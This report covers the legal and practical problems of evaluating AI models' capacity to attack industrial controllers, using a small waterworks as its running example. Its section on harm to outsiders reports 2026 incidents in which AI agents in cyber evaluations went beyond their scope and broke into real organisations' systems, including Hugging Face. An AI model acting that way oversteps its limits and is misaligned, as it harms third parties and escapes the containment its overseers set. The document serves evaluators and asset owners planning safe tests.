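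Some research is lawful even if the vendor objects. In the United States, section 1201 of the copyright statute forbids people to break a digital lock that controls access to software, even on a device they own. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years, and one covers good-faith security research. The researcher must have acquired the device lawfully or have permission from the owner or operator of the system. The work must take place in an environment designed to avoid harm to people, and the researcher must use the findings primarily to make that class of device, or its users, safer. The current exemption dates from October 2024, so anyone planning a test for late 2027 should check that the Librarian has renewed it.

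The exemption removes one legal claim, but a vendor can still sue for breach of contract, and laws against unauthorised computer access still apply. The requirement about purpose is slightly awkward for an AI evaluator, whose main interest is the model. The evaluator would have a stronger case for the exemption if it reported any flaws to the vendor and explained in its plan how the results would help people who run such controllers.

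Under the EU Software Directive (2009/24/EC), a lawful user may observe, study and test how a program works to understand the ideas behind it, while loading or running it as the licence allows. The directive voids any contract term that removes this right. It gives a much narrower right to decompile a program, meaning to turn it back into code a person can read. The user may decompile only the parts needed to make an independently created program work with the original, and only if the information is not already readily available. Siemens' conditions follow these rules closely and add that the customer must first ask Siemens for the interface information.

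For the waterworks, an evaluator in the EU can therefore send commands to the controller and study the responses with little copyright risk. Analysing firmware for an unknown flaw is riskier, because the right to decompile covers compatibility, not searching for weaknesses. Forescout's kind of test requires such analysis, but an evaluator can avoid it by testing with default passwords and ordinary protocols. The directive also gives no right to publish, and ABB's licence is under Swiss law, which is outside the EU. An evaluator who plans to publish comparisons of ABB equipment needs a lawyer's opinion or ABB's written consent.

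### When a vendor sued a tester

The closest precedent is a dispute over office computer security. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, which detects attacks on individual computers, and NSS Labs tested such products. In April 2016 the two companies signed a contract for a private test. CrowdStrike thought the testing was inaccurate, and NSS repeated it. While they were discussing a third round, NSS announced that it would also test Falcon publicly. CrowdStrike accused NSS of getting a copy for that test from Constellation, a CrowdStrike customer.

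CrowdStrike sued on 10 February 2017, four days before NSS was due to present its results at a large industry conference. It asked the court to stop NSS from using Falcon in public tests and from publishing anything about it. CrowdStrike claimed that NSS had broken the private contract, misused trade secrets and led Constellation to break its licence. That licence prohibited competitive analysis and use by third parties, much as the industrial licences do.

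In *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.*, the US District Court for the District of Delaware refused to block NSS's report on any of the grounds CrowdStrike raised. The judge was not persuaded that NSS had used confidential information from the private test in the public one. NSS had tested Falcon as a closed box, recording which attacks it caught, and the judge found no trade secrets in the report. The judge also found no evidence that NSS knew of Constellation's contract. Only the claim that NSS had failed to return or destroy its copy of Falcon seemed arguable, and money could compensate for that. CrowdStrike could publicly correct any errors in the report. The court also cited the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids standard-form contract terms that restrict performance assessments, as a sign that the public has an interest in such tests. NSS published the next day, according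 to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Sues NSS Labs to Prevent Publication of Test Results*.

The ruling gives an AI evaluator only limited protection. The judge was deciding, without the full evidence, whether to grant an emergency order, and did not rule on whether a ban on competitive analysis is valid. NSS also argued that it never had to click through CrowdStrike's terms before the public test. An evaluator that installs Rockwell's engineering software can't argue this, because installing the software means accepting the terms. The Consumer Review Fairness Act protects individuals who sign standard contracts, and an institute or company might not qualify.

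The case also ended badly for NSS. NSS Labs (2019) recounted in its own announcement that it sued CrowdStrike, two other vendors and a testing standards body in September 2018, alleging that they had conspired to avoid independent tests. The US government filed a statement, which the US Department of Justice lists under *NSS Labs, Inc. v. CrowdStrike, Inc., et al* (2019). By then NSS and CrowdStrike had reached a confidential settlement. As part of it, NSS retracted its results for Falcon, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019). Those results had included a "caution" rating, SearchSecurity reported.

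Accounts of how the conspiracy suit ended differ. NSS announced in December 2019 that it had dropped the case but kept the right to sue again. *Injunction & Public Apology*, an undated page by CrowdStrike's lawyers, claims that the dismissal was final and that they later won an injunction and legal fees to enforce the settlement. The page promotes the lawyers' own work, so its account needs checking against court records.

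Nobody outside the settlement can tell whether NSS retracted because the test was poor, because litigation was expensive, or both. To guard against both problems, an evaluator should keep records good enough to defend every result and budget for a lawyer before it publishes. It should also keep private and public work separate. NSS was able to argue that its public test used nothing from the private one. An evaluator that borrows a controller from a vendor and later publishes results from a purchased unit should use different files, and preferably different staff, for each job so that it can make the same argument.

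### Building the bench

Getting the equipment to work together takes more effort than a buyer might expect. Green, Derbyshire and colleagues had more than six years of experience with this work when they wrote *ICS Testbed Tetris*, and they still described building a testbed as a complex challenge with many conflicting requirements. Some of the Lancaster team's solutions are useful for AI tests, but others would distort the results.

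Green and colleagues built four identical small water-tank processes with wiring that is worth copying. All the sensors and actuators have standard plugs, so the researchers could connect a different controller in seconds without switching anything off. An evaluator could use this to replace a controller that an AI model had ruined, or to run the same attack on two makes of controller. The researchers accepted that such a simple process can't represent stealthy attacks that exploit the physics of a plant.

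They also decided against connecting real controllers to a simulated process, because they lacked exact models of sensors and actuators. Zhou and colleagues later used such a simulation for their AI benchmark. The simulation is probably good enough for studying an overflowing tower, since the result depends mainly on how much water goes in and out, but it would be a poor choice for studying how fast a pump wears out.

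The Lancaster network needs changes before an AI model attacks it. Its firewalls let all traffic through by default, and each experiment adds its own rules. Every virtual machine also has a second connection, to a shared management network, for the researchers' convenience. An AI model that took over one machine could use that connection to reach all the others, by a route that no real plant has. The evaluator should block the model's access to the management network and check the firewall rules before each series of attempts. The Lancaster researchers regretted not documenting the system as they built it, and later compiled a list of its known vulnerabilities for new users. In an AI test, that list has to stay on a computer that the model cannot reach.

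Suppose the bench for the waterworks has two identical controllers, one for the pump and another at the tower to read the level sensor. Prices vary with the model and its accessories, so let C be a distributor's quoted price for one controller.

| | Bought | Borrowed from a utility |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers at the start | 3C, for two and a spare | Nothing |
| Engineering software | A licence | Usually a licence of the evaluator's own |
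| The AI model ruins one unit | Fit the spare | Stop the test and owe the utility C |
| Test of a newer model six months later | Use the same bench | Negotiate another loan |
| Firmware | Whatever the vendor supplies | The version the plant runs |

Borrowing saves at most the price of the three controllers, 3C, and the staff time it takes can easily cancel that saving. If a controller costs 1,000 and a day of an engineer's time costs 500 (both invented figures), three controllers cost the same as six working days. Buying would then be cheaper if negotiating the loan and returning the units in their original state took more than six days. Borrowing makes more sense when the controllers are expensive, or when the plant runs a model or firmware version no longer on sale. An evaluator with very little money could start from a cheaper design, such as the one *LICSTER* (Sauer, 2019) proposes for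 education and research.

A free trial of the engineering software is unlikely to last long enough for the test. If the evaluator gives two AI models 20 attempts each, and each attempt takes half a day including the time to restore the bench, the attempts fill 20 working days, or four weeks. A 30-day trial would leave two days to build and check everything. The evaluator could prepare on a simulator and start the trial only when the controllers are wired up, but one ruined controller or failed restoration would still push the test past the end of the trial.

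## Obtaining plant configurations from asset owners

Once a test bench is built, its controllers still need a program and settings, and testing whether an AI model understands a real plant requires that plant's own records. Owners have good reason to guard those records more closely than the equipment. Anyone can buy the pump controller a waterworks uses, so an attacker learns little from seeing one. The plant configuration shows the controller's network address, the register that starts the pump and the level at which the alarm sounds. An attacker who knew these details could show the operator a steady water level of 70 per cent while the tower overflowed.

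A leak is also hard to undo. An owner can replace a ruined controller, but it would have to change network addresses and rewrite control logic to make a leaked configuration useless. Even then, physical details such as the tower's height would stay the same. Integrators often reuse a program from one client to the next, so a leak could expose other towns too. The integrator may also own rights in the program, so the owner should check its contract with the integrator before promising anyone a copy.

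### What the confidentiality rules allow

The main rules mostly set conditions on sharing rather than forbid it. The relevant standard for the North American power grid is CIP-011, which is written by NERC, the grid's reliability body, and approved by FERC, the US energy regulator. It requires owners of control systems with a medium or high impact on the grid to have methods for identifying sensitive system information and handling it securely. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard CIP-011-3* (2019) includes "exchange or sharing" among the stages that need secure handling, which suggests that the standard doesn't ban sharing.

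The protected category is information that someone could use to gain unauthorised access to a control system or threaten its security. NERC's *CIP Definitions* (2024) excludes a device name or a single network address without context, but includes a collection of addresses or a network layout. Its examples do not mention control logic, signal names or set points. One signal name resembles a device name, but a full list that pairs names with registers would help an attacker considerably, so a cautious owner will probably protect it.

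In March 2026, FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved a successor, CIP-011-4.1, and a revised definition. The new definition adds shared virtual infrastructure but keeps the same exclusions, so it should make little difference to an evaluator's request. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), the new standard becomes mandatory in 2028, but utilities can adopt it from November 2026.

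Individual utilities may add their own conditions. According to the contract wording in Law Insider's *Confidential BCSI definition*, VELCO, which runs Vermont's transmission grid, requires a background check and its own training before it shares this information. Utilities may also be more careful than usual in 2026 because the information protection requirement is one of the regulators' areas of focus for the year, according to *CIP-011-3 R1* (Mejia, 2026).

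A separate US rule protects critical energy/electric infrastructure information (CEII), which includes detailed engineering information that could help someone plan an attack. FERC's *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)* (2020) covers information that companies submit to FERC or that FERC produces. It does not restrict what a utility does with records it never submitted. An evaluator can request CEII from FERC, but it must explain why it needs the information and whether anything else would serve, and it must sign a non-disclosure agreement. FERC is unlikely to hold a plant's control program, so this route is more useful for studying a grid than a controller. The Department of Energy's parallel rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), excludes facilities used for local distribution of electricity.

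The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 covers other sectors, including water. When owners voluntarily give security information to the US government, the Act protects it from release under freedom-of-information law. The Act restricts the government and those who receive the information through the government, so the waterworks can still give its original records to an evaluator.

In the EU, the NIS2 Directive (2022/2555) requires operators in sectors such as electricity and drinking water to manage their cyber risks, including risks from suppliers. An owner may share a configuration but should be able to justify how it did so. The directive mainly covers medium-sized and larger organisations, so a small town's utility may fall outside it. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive (2022/2557) lets critical operators request background checks on people with access to their information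 or control systems, under conditions that each member state sets.

The UK's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 likewise require proportionate security measures but do not ban disclosure. For drinking water, they apply to suppliers serving at least 200,000 people, which would include a large company running a small works. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would amend them, so an evaluator should check the current text. In any of these countries, the government can classify information about a particular site, and an evaluator without clearance then cannot obtain it.

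Neither CIP-011 nor the CEII rule applies to the small-town waterworks in the United States. Whether to share the file depends mostly on the owner, its contracts and its lawyers. If the evaluator is a public university, the owner should also ask whether someone could obtain the file through a public-records request.

### What a hosted model receives

A utility can encrypt a configuration in storage and in transit. But a model cannot plan an attack from an encrypted file, so a model on its developer's servers has to receive readable text. NERC's *Primer for Cloud and BCSI Protection* (2025), a draft guideline, says that encrypting information in use "may not be practical or even an option" and suggests access controls instead.

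NERC's *Usage of Cloud Solutions for BES Cyber System Information (BCSI)* (2023) explains that, under the CIP standards, a person has access to this information if they can both obtain and use it. An AI developer's employee who can open stored conversations therefore has access. If the developer grants that access, the utility need not authorise each employee individually, but its information protection programme must address the access, and the utility remains responsible for compliance. If the developer rents its servers from a cloud company, the utility has to consider both companies' staff.

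Before releasing anything to a hosted model, the owner, evaluator and developer need to agree on several matters:

- **Retention.** The agreement should say how long the developer keeps prompts, replies and the output of any tools, including in backups.
- **Staff access.** An attack test is likely to trigger the developer's monitoring for misuse. The developer may then keep the conversation longer than usual and have someone read it, so the parties should arrange an exemption or name the reviewers.
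- **Training use.** The contract should rule it out, because deleting the file would not remove what a model had already learned from it.
- **Hosting location.** NERC's primer warns that a US owner may have weaker legal recourse if a breach happens while its data is abroad.

Electric utilities may already have contract language for some of this. The *Model Procurement Contract* from EEI, the association of US investor-owned electric companies, covers AI services and defines CEII. In December 2025, nine agencies published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. According to Government Technology, it advises owners to consider how others could access or use sensitive OT data.

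The evaluator can reduce the exposure by changing where the model runs.

| | Hosted model | Dedicated environment | Open-weight model on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could read the file | Some staff of the developer and its cloud provider | Fewer outside staff, depending on the contract | People the owner admits |
| Choice of model | Usually the widest | Models the developer agrees to run there | Open-weight models only |
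| Extra work | Negotiating and checking the terms | Building and auditing the environment | Providing computers and staff |
| Whose capability the result measures | The hosted model's | The same model's, if the version and settings match | The open-weight model's |

A dedicated environment reduces the risk from shared infrastructure, one of those listed in Texas RE's *BCSI in the Cloud* (2026), but the model still works on readable text. Cloud companies offer help with the design. Banerji and Martz's *New Compliance Guide*, for example, announces Amazon's guide for utilities that keep protected information on its servers. A provider's guide does not replace an independent check, though, and NERC's *BCSI in the Cloud Tabletop Exercise* (2023) found that both utilities and auditors had difficulty evaluating cloud controls.

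Running an open-weight model on site gives the owner the most control, but it can't show what the strongest models could do to the plant. The best open-weight model in Frenos's planning tests did far worse than the three strongest models.

Security firms also sell AI that runs at the customer's site. Dragos promises that customer data never leaves the customer's environment when EmberAI is in use, according to Help Net Security's *Dragos unveils OT-native AI to help critical infrastructure teams prioritize threats faster*. Dragos cites the research firm Gartner, which advises against feeding operational data into a cloud-based model. Dragos has a commercial interest in that advice. EmberAI is also a tool for defenders, so an evaluator can't use it to measure an attacker's model. Still, the concern about exposing operational data is common. Infobae reports that US utilities with access to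 Anthropic's restricted models are also working out how to use them without exposing their networks.

### Preparing a file for release

The evaluator should request only the records it needs to test its claim. To test whether a model can overfill the tower, the evaluator needs the records for the pump, tower and connecting network, but not those for chemical dosing. The owner can then replace identifying or dangerous details. It should do this on its own computers and keep the list that matches real values to invented ones.

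Next, the owner's engineer reviews the package as a whole, because details that are harmless separately can identify a plant in combination. NERC's definition treats network addresses the same way. The engineer should also open the project file in the engineering software and look for old program versions, user names and comments that a printed copy might not show.

FERC's *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information General Non-Disclosure Agreement* (2025) is a useful template for access agreements, even for a waterworks. Recipients may discuss the information only with other authorised recipients and use it only for the purpose they stated. They must report a breach within two business days and return or destroy the information within fifteen days of a written request. The agreement has no exception for AI services, so anyone who holds actual critical energy/electric infrastructure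 information (CEII) should get an answer from FERC before giving it to a hosted model. A violation can bring a criminal fine of up to $25,000 a day for each offence.

When the evaluator deletes the file, it also has to delete backups, copies of virtual machines and the transcripts of the model's attempts, which may repeat much of the file. NERC's primer advises against relying on encrypting the information and destroying the key. The evaluator may still need evidence if someone disputes the result later, so the owner could keep the released file and the full transcripts while the evaluator keeps a cryptographic hash of each, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents.

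### The waterworks file, field by field

Suppose the waterworks has a high-level alarm at 90 per cent. Its owner could release the file as follows.

| Field | Owner's version | Released version | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site details | Town, staff names, phone numbers | None | Very small, unless the attacker has to deceive staff |
| Passwords | The real ones | Invented ones of similar strength | Default passwords would make the attack too easy |
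| Network addresses | The real ones | Invented ones, the same throughout | Very small; with no addresses, the model would have to search |
| Network layout | Machines, connections and firewall rules | The same | Without the firewall rules, the model may get a route that the plant blocks |
| Controller and firmware | Exact model and version | The same | A generic label would hide flaws specific to that version |
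| Control logic | Pump program with engineers' comments | The program without comments | The model has fewer clues; removing protective logic would make the attack easier |
| Signal names | TOWER_LEVEL, PUMP_RUN | S017, S018 | The model has to work out what each signal means |
| Set points | 50 and 80 per cent | 45 and 75 per cent | Small, if the simulation uses the same values |
| Alarm limit | 90 per cent | 85 per cent | Small, if the simulation matches; with no limit, the model can't plan around the alarm |

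Changes to the configuration file can make the test harder or easier than an attack on the real plant. Omissions can also make the model seem more capable than it is. For example, if the network records don't show a separately wired pump cut-out, the simulation would let the model overfill a tower that can't overflow that way in the real plant. After preparing the file, the evaluator should run its scripted attack again, because an inconsistent replacement can break the test bench.

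Replacing signal names with codes makes the plant's process harder to understand, so a low score may understate what a model could do with the original file. Names like TOWER_LEVEL and PUMP_RUN immediately reveal what to attack. If the file lists S017 and S018 instead, the model has to infer that they are a tank and a pump from the fact that one value rises after the other switches on. A real attacker might have the original file, since the group behind the recent US campaign copied project files from controllers. Whether such a copy includes the signal names depends on the controller.

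It is not yet clear how much the names matter. Comparing the makes of controller in *PLCBench* would not isolate the effect, because the controllers differ in more than how they label signals. An evaluator could measure it by running an open-weight model at the owner's site on the file with and without the names. If the model succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts with the names and 5 of 20 without them (invented figures), a result from the stripped file alone would badly understate how well the model does with the original. A stronger model might depend less on the names, so the evaluator couldn't simply scale up its score on the stripped file by the same factor.

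Owners may do better to keep names that describe the equipment and remove only the parts that identify the place. TANK_LEVEL reveals little, because almost every waterworks has a tank. Its register number is more dangerous, but the owner can change the register numbers in both the file and the test bench. The model can then still use the descriptive names, but someone who steals the file can't send its commands directly to the real plant. The thief would still learn how the pump program works, so the owner has to decide whether that is acceptable.

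### Substitutes for a real configuration

If the owner refuses to share a current plant's configuration, the evaluator can ask for the records of a retired plant. These records contain real engineering decisions, including untidy ones that a researcher might not invent. But the owner may still use the same program or passwords elsewhere, so the records need the same review as current ones. A plant that closed ten years ago may also have had older controllers and simpler network protection than plants running today.

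Operators of training plants and research laboratories can share their configurations more freely. PNNL's model waterworks, for example, has realistic devices and a realistic physical process, but it is a weaker guide to any one town's program and alarm settings. Designers of training plants may also include weaknesses for students to find.

Synthetic configurations are the easiest to publish, and publishing them lets other researchers repeat the test. Zhou and colleagues wrote their own control programs and checked that each process ran steadily and that a scripted attack could succeed. Passing those checks doesn't show that the benchmark resembles a utility's plant. If an evaluator has an AI model write the configuration, the result may be tidier and easier for another model to read than a program that several engineers have altered over twenty years. An engineer from a utility could review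 a synthetic configuration without sharing any of the utility's files.

Commercial models built from an owner's data are meant to match the plant more closely. Frenos (2026) advertises a free one-day assessment that builds a digital twin, a software copy of the plant's network, from existing network configuration and security data. The assessment doesn't scan or touch the live systems, which protects the plant from disruption. But the owner still has to give Frenos sensitive records, so the confidentiality problem remains.

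Frenos has published figures on its software's speed but not its accuracy. At an industrial security event, the software ran 154,000 simulations in just over 17 minutes and found 18 attack paths into an area with Rockwell and Siemens equipment. That is about 150 simulations a second, but Frenos advertises hundreds of millions a second in the same announcement, so the two figures presumably measure different things. Frenos doesn't report how many of the 18 paths would work on the real network, or how many real paths the software missed. The inputs Frenos names would help show whether an attacker can reach the pump controller, but would probably not be enough to show whether the tower would overflow.

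An owner could test any substitute against its plant's records without releasing them. At the waterworks, the engineer could take a day when the pump failed, reproduce the failure in the substitute, and compare the resulting tower levels and alarms with the records from that day. The owner would then tell the evaluator only how far the levels differed and whether the same alarms sounded. To test the network, the engineer could check whether the real firewalls permit a sample of the connections that the substitute allows.

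## Who is liable when a test causes damage or finds a flaw

Before a vendor lends a controller or a utility releases a configuration, its lawyers will ask who pays if the test goes wrong. They may worry that the test could damage equipment or injure someone, or that the AI agent could leave the test environment and attack a third party. They may also worry that the test could reveal a flaw the vendor then has to deal with, or show that an asset owner has broken security rules. Different laws apply to each of these risks, so a single clause disclaiming all liability is a poor way to handle them.

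### Damage to equipment or people

In the AI tests of 2025 and 2026, the only known damage to industrial equipment is the controller that Forescout ruined. In 2005 Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, reported several accidents caused by human penetration testers, who are permitted to attack a system to find its weaknesses. One tester sent a routine message to every address on a network to see which devices answered, and an idle robotic arm swung through 180 degrees. The person in the room happened to be out of reach. A similar scan in a chip factory destroyed $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. Consultants testing a gas utility's office network strayed into the control system, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

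These cases are old, and newer devices probably tolerate scans better, but plants keep equipment for decades. An AI agent in a capability test is also usually trying to cause a physical effect, which none of these testers was.

If an evaluator ruins a borrowed controller, the lender can generally claim under the loan agreement, or in negligence if the evaluator was careless. If the agreement doesn't mention damage, the two sides may argue over whether the lender accepted that risk by lending equipment to be attacked. Lost income is harder to recover. US and English courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, so a utility that loses four hours of supply but has no broken equipment may recover nothing unless the contract provides for it.

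Liability rules are stricter for injuries. English law voids any contract term that excludes liability for death or injury caused by negligence. In the United States, workers' compensation usually prevents employees from suing their own employer, but not from suing another company. A utility's engineer who is hurt while visiting a laboratory could therefore sue the laboratory, whatever the two organisations had agreed.

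### Harm to outsiders

In 2026 AI agents reached real people and organisations during several tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July evaluation in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI ended the runs within about an hour of the first alert and found no resulting real-world harm, though it concedes that human vigilance prevented harm in several cases. It contacted the affected parties, and it briefed authorities including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

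Other incidents happened in tests involving Irregular, a firm that runs cyber evaluations for AI developers. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta compromised real systems, and that Irregular would not say whether the problem had affected other clients. Anthropic searched 141,006 past runs and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. OpenAI (2026) disclosed one affected website.

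None of these accounts mentions industrial equipment, but in an OT test the outsider could be another utility that has the same make of controller connected to the internet.

All of these organisations have since changed their practices or promised to. AISI now requires a reason for giving an agent internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action during a run. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, then resumed them after asking testers to commit to the practices in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Testers have to verify the isolation before every evaluation, state the scope in every prompt, confirm that the task is solvable, and end any run that goes outside the scope. OpenAI promised to review its rules on scope, stopping and notification, and Irregular is writing a paper on containment.

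A vendor or utility could attach Anthropic's list to its contract almost unchanged, but it should add a deadline for notification, because a utility would want to know within hours that an agent might have touched its controllers. Anthropic saw the first signs on 23 July and told the three organisations on 27 July. According to OpenAI, AISI detected its incident on 28 July and informed OpenAI on 3 August.

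The contract should also name who checks that the test is isolated. Anthropic blames the open connection on a misunderstanding with Irregular, and says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is sensible for repairs, but it doesn't settle which company would owe a victim money.

### Computer misuse law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or to intentionally damage one by sending it harmful code or commands. It also lets victims sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop victims from suing or states from prosecuting under their own laws.

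Liability under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also depends on permission and on what the accused knew. One offence covers unauthorised acts that cause or risk serious damage, such as disrupting a water or energy supply, and the worst cases can carry a life sentence. The Act has long lacked a specific defence for good-faith research. Ministers said in late 2025 that they were considering one, so evaluators should check the current text.

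Under both laws, an evaluator may attack its own test bench, or someone else's with the owner's permission. If the agent then attacks a stranger's computer, that attack is unauthorised, but a prosecutor still has to prove what the people running the test knew or intended. That would be difficult if the cause was an honest mistake in the network settings, and easier if the staff had seen an agent leave the test before and carried on regardless. A victim who sues for negligence has an easier case to prove, since the question is whether the evaluator took reasonable care. After the disclosures of 2026, an evaluator could hardly claim that nobody foresaw the danger.

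### Lawsuits so far

Nobody appears to have sued an outside evaluator, an equipment vendor or an asset owner over damage caused by an AI test, though there may have been private claims. In August, Martin asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether affected organisations were considering legal action and whether police had been in touch, and none answered. CrowdStrike's suit against NSS Labs concerned the use of CrowdStrike's software and the publication of results, not damage.

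The known suits are against OpenAI and mainly concern its own testing. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) describes a suit that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest group, filed in California on 29 September. LASST claims that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in knowingly or through wilful blindness. Proving this would help it meet the law's state-of-mind requirement. LASST wants a court order restricting OpenAI's conduct.

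LASST was not the victim of the break-in, and Hugging Face has not joined the suit, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. The group argues that it had to divert staff and money to respond to the incident. California's unfair competition law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, so OpenAI could contest whether LASST meets that requirement. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", as The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports.

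A state attorney general doesn't face that obstacle. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), California's attorney general accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The state sued on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance, and it seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Florida's attorney general has separately asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved, according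 to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026).

If California wins, other states could make much the same argument against an outside evaluator, because that argument rests on poor containment and not on who built the model. California has also passed a law that prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, as Lotz explains. The law covers users of an AI system as well as its developers. Many other questions remain open, and Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is legally unsettled.

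### Flaws that a vendor has to act on

A vendor may also worry about a test that goes as planned and finds a flaw in its controller. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets rules for products with digital elements, including controllers and engineering software. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Manufacturers that fail to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

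The duty covers products that were on the market before the Act, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The testing firm Element says it continues after the vendor's support has ended, as long as the product remains in use. Many controllers in working plants predate the Act and are no longer supported.

An attack inside a properly authorised test should not trigger the reporting duty. The definition in Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* requires reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has exploited the flaw "without permission of the system owner". An evaluator attacking a test bench with the owner's consent meets neither condition. Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ* cites the Commission's guidance for the same conclusion about flaws found in good-faith testing or in a laboratory. This summary of the guidance is second-hand, but it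 matches the wording of the definition.

The answer could change in two situations. An evaluator might build a test from the files of a real intrusion and discover that the intruder had used an unknown flaw. Once the vendor learns of this, it has evidence of malicious exploitation and 24 hours to report it. An agent might also leave the test and use the flaw on a stranger's controller without permission. It is unclear whether an evaluator that meant no harm counts as a malicious actor, but a cautious vendor would report it anyway. The evaluator and the waterworks don't file this report in either case because, as the security firm Citadelo points out, the duty falls on the manufacturer, not the customer or operator.

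The Act's wider duty to fix flaws takes effect on 11 December 2027 and does not cover products sold before then unless someone substantially modifies them. A vendor that learns in 2026 of a flaw in a controller it sold in 2015 therefore has no duty under the Act to fix it.

A manufacturer may still be unwise to ignore the finding. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts must take safety-related cybersecurity requirements into account, and a manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a security update that the product needed to remain safe. A court can also order the manufacturer to hand over evidence, and a test report showing that it had been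 told of the flaw two years earlier would be very damaging.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it does not cover property used exclusively for business, so a utility can't use it to recover the cost of a ruined controller. If a criminal exploits a known flaw in the pump controller and the overflowing tower floods a house, the householder might have a claim against the vendor, and the criminal's involvement would not reduce that claim. The AI model is also software, so its developer could face similar claims, though it has a defence if it never put the model on the market.

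The directive gives little protection to a vendor that avoids learning about flaws in its products. Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but what the vendor itself chose to find out is irrelevant. An evaluator can also buy the same controller and find the flaw without the vendor's help. A vendor that takes part at least hears about the flaw early and can negotiate the date on which the details are published.

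### Penalties for an asset owner

An asset owner could discover through a test that it has broken its regulator's rules. For example, the configuration it prepares for an evaluator might show a forgotten connection between the office network and the controllers. North American power companies can be fined more than $1 million a day for each violation of NERC's standards. In 2019 NERC imposed a $10 million penalty on one utility for 127 violations. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover for the most important operators, and the UK's limit is £17 million. A small-town waterworks, which falls outside NERC's standards and probably outside NIS2, is much less exposed to such fines.

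No public case exists of a regulator fining an owner for something that an AI test revealed. The risk depends mainly on how the owner responds to the finding. NERC gives credit for reporting a violation voluntarily and fixing it promptly, but the penalty would be worse if the owner had a test report and did not act on it for a year. Some owners have their lawyers commission security work to keep the results confidential, but this does not always succeed. In 2020 a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on its data breach.

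US owners may also have some protection under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) explains that the Act shields companies from liability when they share data about threats and vulnerabilities with the government or each other. The Act also limits regulators' use of that data in enforcement. It has lapsed twice, and Congress has extended it only to 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) describes a House bill that would extend it to 2035, but the December expiry date had not changed as of 23 November, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

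Even while in force, the Act covers only information sharing. It does not protect against claims for damage during a test, and a regulator can still find the same violation in an ordinary audit. The information it covers is limited to threat indicators and defensive measures, so a full plant configuration might not qualify. An owner should therefore write confidentiality terms that would still work if the Act lapsed again.

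### What to put in the contract

The table matches each risk to the people who might make a claim and the terms that help.

| Risk | Who might claim | Useful terms |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to equipment or people | The equipment's owner, an injured person | An agreed price for each device, power to stop, insurance |
| Harm to outsiders | The victim, a prosecutor or a state | Written authorisation, an isolation check by a named party, an indemnity, a deadline for notification |
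| A flaw in a product | The vendor's customers, EU authorities | A named contact for reports, proof that the test was authorised |
| An owner's breach of its rules | The owner's regulator | Findings go to the owner first, with time to repair and report |

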